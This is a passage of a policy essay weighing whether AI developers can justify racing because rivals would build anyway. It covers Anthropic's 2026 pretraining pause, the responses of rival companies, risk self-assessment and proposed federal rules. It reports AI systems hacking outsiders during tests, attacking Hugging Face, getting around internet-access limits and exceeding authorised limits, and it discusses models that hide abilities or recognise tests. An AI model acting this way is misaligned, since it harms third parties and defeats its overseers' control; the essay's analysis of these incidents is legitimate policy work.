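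However, the premise is often true only in a weaker form than the argument requires. Others may build the system eventually, but a leader's departure could still affect when and how they do it. In the earlier example, rivals carry a 20% risk if Magma stops. Suppose that stopping might persuade them to slow down or accept regulation, which would cut their risk to 5%. If the chance of persuading them is *p*, stopping leaves an expected risk of (20 − 15*p*)%. Continuing leaves 17.7%, so stopping is better once *p* is above about 15%. To justify continuing, Magma's leaders would have to be more than about 85% confident that rivals would not follow them.

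Magma could reasonably be that confident if it would simply disappear from the market. Its engineers would find jobs at other companies and its customers would buy other models, so its rivals might end up stronger. A public, conditional offer to stop might do better than leaving, because Magma would be asking something of its rivals and could resume if they refused.

The premise that others will go ahead can also become self-fulfilling when every company relies on it. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company cannot avoid those risks on its own, but if five companies each continue because the other four will, the risks are unavoidable only because all five treat them that way. Governments with authority over all five could make the premise false, and so could an agreement that each company trusted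 the others to keep.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests a way to test how much a company's position depends on this premise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he asks Amodei to respond to the blogger Scott Alexander, who requested that Amodei say so if he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz suspects that he would not. Amodei also opposes a pause because AI has great benefits and because he believes that companies can build it safely, and neither reason depends on what rivals do. A developer who would continue even if everyone else agreed to stop can't honestly justify continuing by pointing to its rivals.

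China makes a conditional pause harder, since American companies could all agree to it and still face Chinese competitors. Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and he doubts that China would advance the frontier very far if American companies slowed down. If he is right, the first premise is weakest for China, the case its defenders cite most often. But his view is a forecast, and the measured lag of about seven months doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would move without American models to learn from.

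### Who counts as careful

Nearly every developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. The natural reply is that "careful" describes a company's conduct rather than its intentions, so outsiders can compare what each company tests, what it withholds, how it protects its weights and whether it has ever given up money to reduce a risk.

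Anthropic's record by this standard is mixed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. Calvin objected that version 3 of the scaling policy had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give adequate assurances about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker compliance framework alongside that policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. After Claude hacked outsiders during tests, the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later walked back that claim.

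Amodei answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI; its strict filtering of biological requests; its delay of Mythos; and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and doesn't think they were schemes for Anthropic's own benefit, but he believes other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

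Both lists are about conduct, and they support a narrower claim than that Anthropic is more careful overall. A company can be unusually strict about biological weapons but ordinary in how it supervises its own research models. Whether its continued AI development makes the world safer then depends on which of these dangers matters most.

A developer's conduct can also change. Anthropic's commitment to pause was once part of the evidence that the company was careful, but Anthropic replaced it when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. Anthropic could reply that a promise to fall behind careless rivals would never have made the public safer. That is a good defence of the change, but it also means that outsiders should discount any present commitment whose cost depends on what competitors do. Anthropic also went public in November 2026, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial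 public offering on record, so it now has more shareholders who may object to an expensive delay.

A developer that hears little about a rival's safety work may conclude that the rival does little, when it has only kept the work private. The timing model showed that this kind of mistake leads a developer to deploy too early. Anthropic's second commitment reduces the danger somewhat, because it makes a competitor's good safeguards a reason for Anthropic to slow down. But the commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so one secretive company would be enough to prevent it from taking effect.

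### What a place at the front achieves

A careful company could reduce the total risk by staying ahead in two ways. It might build a safe and powerful system first and use it to protect the world from unsafe ones. Or it might influence its competitors while the race continues, through research they can copy and practices they feel pressure to match.

Amodei relies on the second. He calls it a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar but less regular effect among customers and the media.

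This is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. It is less convincing for a long delay, because a competitor would lose far more by delaying than it could gain in recruitment. Amodei is also an interested party, and he doesn't measure how much safer the other companies became.

He openly accepts a downside, which is that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considers this a bad tradeoff because even the industry's best practices are still far from adequate for superintelligence.

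How far ahead a company has to be therefore matters, and Anthropic has given different answers. Amodei writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. One of Calvin's complaints was about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's footnote is right, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while staying a little behind the frontier, where it would accelerate others less. It would need models good enough to study and sell, but not necessarily the best.

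Defenders of the stronger claim reasonably answer that some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so a company in second place would study them late. Governments may also listen more to the leader. These benefits have to be weighed against how much the leader speeds up AI development, and nobody has measured either.

If no one knows how to control a superintelligent system, it matters less whether a careful competitor builds it first. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has called the competition to build one a suicide race, because humanity would lose control whoever won. Suppose a careful project's system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless project's has a 70% chance. A win by the careful project lowers the risk by only ten percentage points. Suppose also that an agreement to stop would cut the risk to 10%, but that an attempt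 to reach one has only a one-in-four chance of success and the careless project wins if it fails. The attempt is still worth making, because the overall risk would be 55% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 70%), compared with 60% if the careful project won the race.

A developer can continue its work and campaign for an agreement at the same time, but the work may undermine the campaign. Each new model gives competitors another reason to believe that the developer won't stop, and gives the developer's investors more to lose if it does.

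### Judging one's own risk

To apply the last premise, a company has to estimate the danger of its own work and compare it with a benefit that only it claims to provide. In the example at the start, Magma's leaders should continue only if their own systems carry a risk below about 4.8%. If they believe the risk is 2% and it is actually two and a half times that, they should stop. Published estimates of the risk from AI vary by much more than that.

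The errors are also unlikely to be random, even if everyone is honest. People who think their company's work is too dangerous tend to leave, and those who remain have careers and shares that depend on continuing. They also know their own safeguards in detail but learn about their competitors' mostly through incidents and rumours.

Small marginal risks can also add up to a large total. Suppose five companies each contribute two percentage points to a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each can correctly say that the risk would still be 8% if it alone stopped. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. This lets readers see the full 10% risk, but it doesn't oblige any company to stop.

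Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the company can, or why he expects to notice if it couldn't. Whether he would notice is the right question to ask about Karnofsky's scenario, in which a misaligned system behaves well under testing, because the evidence that should make the company stop might never appear, or might appear too late.

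Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its reasoning in enough detail for others to challenge. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice, partly because earlier models did not have it. The report also says the assessment could be wrong if models have stronger covert abilities or are better at recognising tests than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer.

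Outside review is the obvious check on a company's trust in itself. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, Anthropic must arrange a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, can publish their disagreements, and get 30 days to comment. But Anthropic doesn't yet promise to wait for their findings before its board considers the report, so the findings could come after the decision under review.

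### What happened when companies slowed down

Anthropic's delay in 2026 offers a first test of whether rivals take advantage of a pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't satisfactory by January.

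Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal.

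A six-week delay takes up a substantial part of a short lead. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. A company that believed any delay would be disastrous would not have given up that much time.

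The delay is much smaller relative to the speed of Anthropic's own progress, which METR estimates had recently doubled on well-specified tasks. If that estimate held for a whole year, 46 weeks of work would bring as much improvement on those tasks as 92 weeks did at the earlier rate. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time.

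The reactions of Anthropic's rivals are hard to interpret. A few hours after Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The statement neither announced a matching pause nor openly tried to exploit Anthropic's. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI plans to begin its next pretraining run, so they can't tell whether it changed its schedule.

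Critics of the pause pointed to Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as having seen "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which can then do the same. The last of the four models came out 12 days before Amodei made the delay public, so Google can't have been responding to him. The releases show that a strong competitor was moving fast anyway, which supports the first premise, but they give no evidence that a pause makes competitors speed up.

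OpenAI had stopped some of its work earlier in the year. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September it again paused work with its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI was responding to problems with its own systems, and each stop would have been sensible even if it had no rivals. But the stops show that a leading developer can stop while competing with others, without waiting for them to stop too. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one model had not delayed its successor for long.

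Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay in September when he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He implied that each company can take enough care by itself, which is the opposite of the collective action argument. It is unknown whether the delay changed any competitor's plans.

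The clearest case of one company matching another involved inspection rather than speed. In his first essay on pacing the frontier, in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed that month, recommended similar steps. This is what the Race to the Top predicts. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators full "employee-like access", partly to protect their intellectual property.

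Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, and investors may have expected the delay to end on time. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that financial markets make any voluntary slowdown impossible.

None of these cases properly tests how rivals respond to a pause. Companies plan releases months ahead, so a model released in the week after a competitor's pause was almost certainly already planned. Anthropic also began its delay before announcing it, so the others had no chance to reciprocate during the first weeks. Nobody can observe what Google or OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had not delayed.

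### From voluntary pauses to rules

Amodei concludes that voluntary restraint isn't enough. He proposes federal legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also slow the development of frontier models and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Government agencies could block the training or deployment of models that reached capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

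The speed limit is the most specific part. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a newly trained frontier model may help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension. If a company uses each new model to help train the next and would otherwise start immediately, a 90-day wait adds three months to every generation. Companies that obeyed the law would not lose ground to each other, because they would all face the same delay.

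A law of this kind would directly weaken the first premise, since a careful company would no longer need to assume that its domestic rivals would go ahead without safeguards. Anthropic had already begun to move in this direction in October, when it said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports.

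Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the proposal would favour the companies now in front. He argues that rules for developers who can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also thinks that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have power over it. An earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress gives the objection about favouring leading companies some support. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei takes a stronger position in his November essay, where he argues that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed and that complying with them should not protect a company from liability.

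American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either builds, so developers can still cite China as the reason to continue. Export controls may give American developers more time to work carefully, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that an American offer to slow down is sincere.
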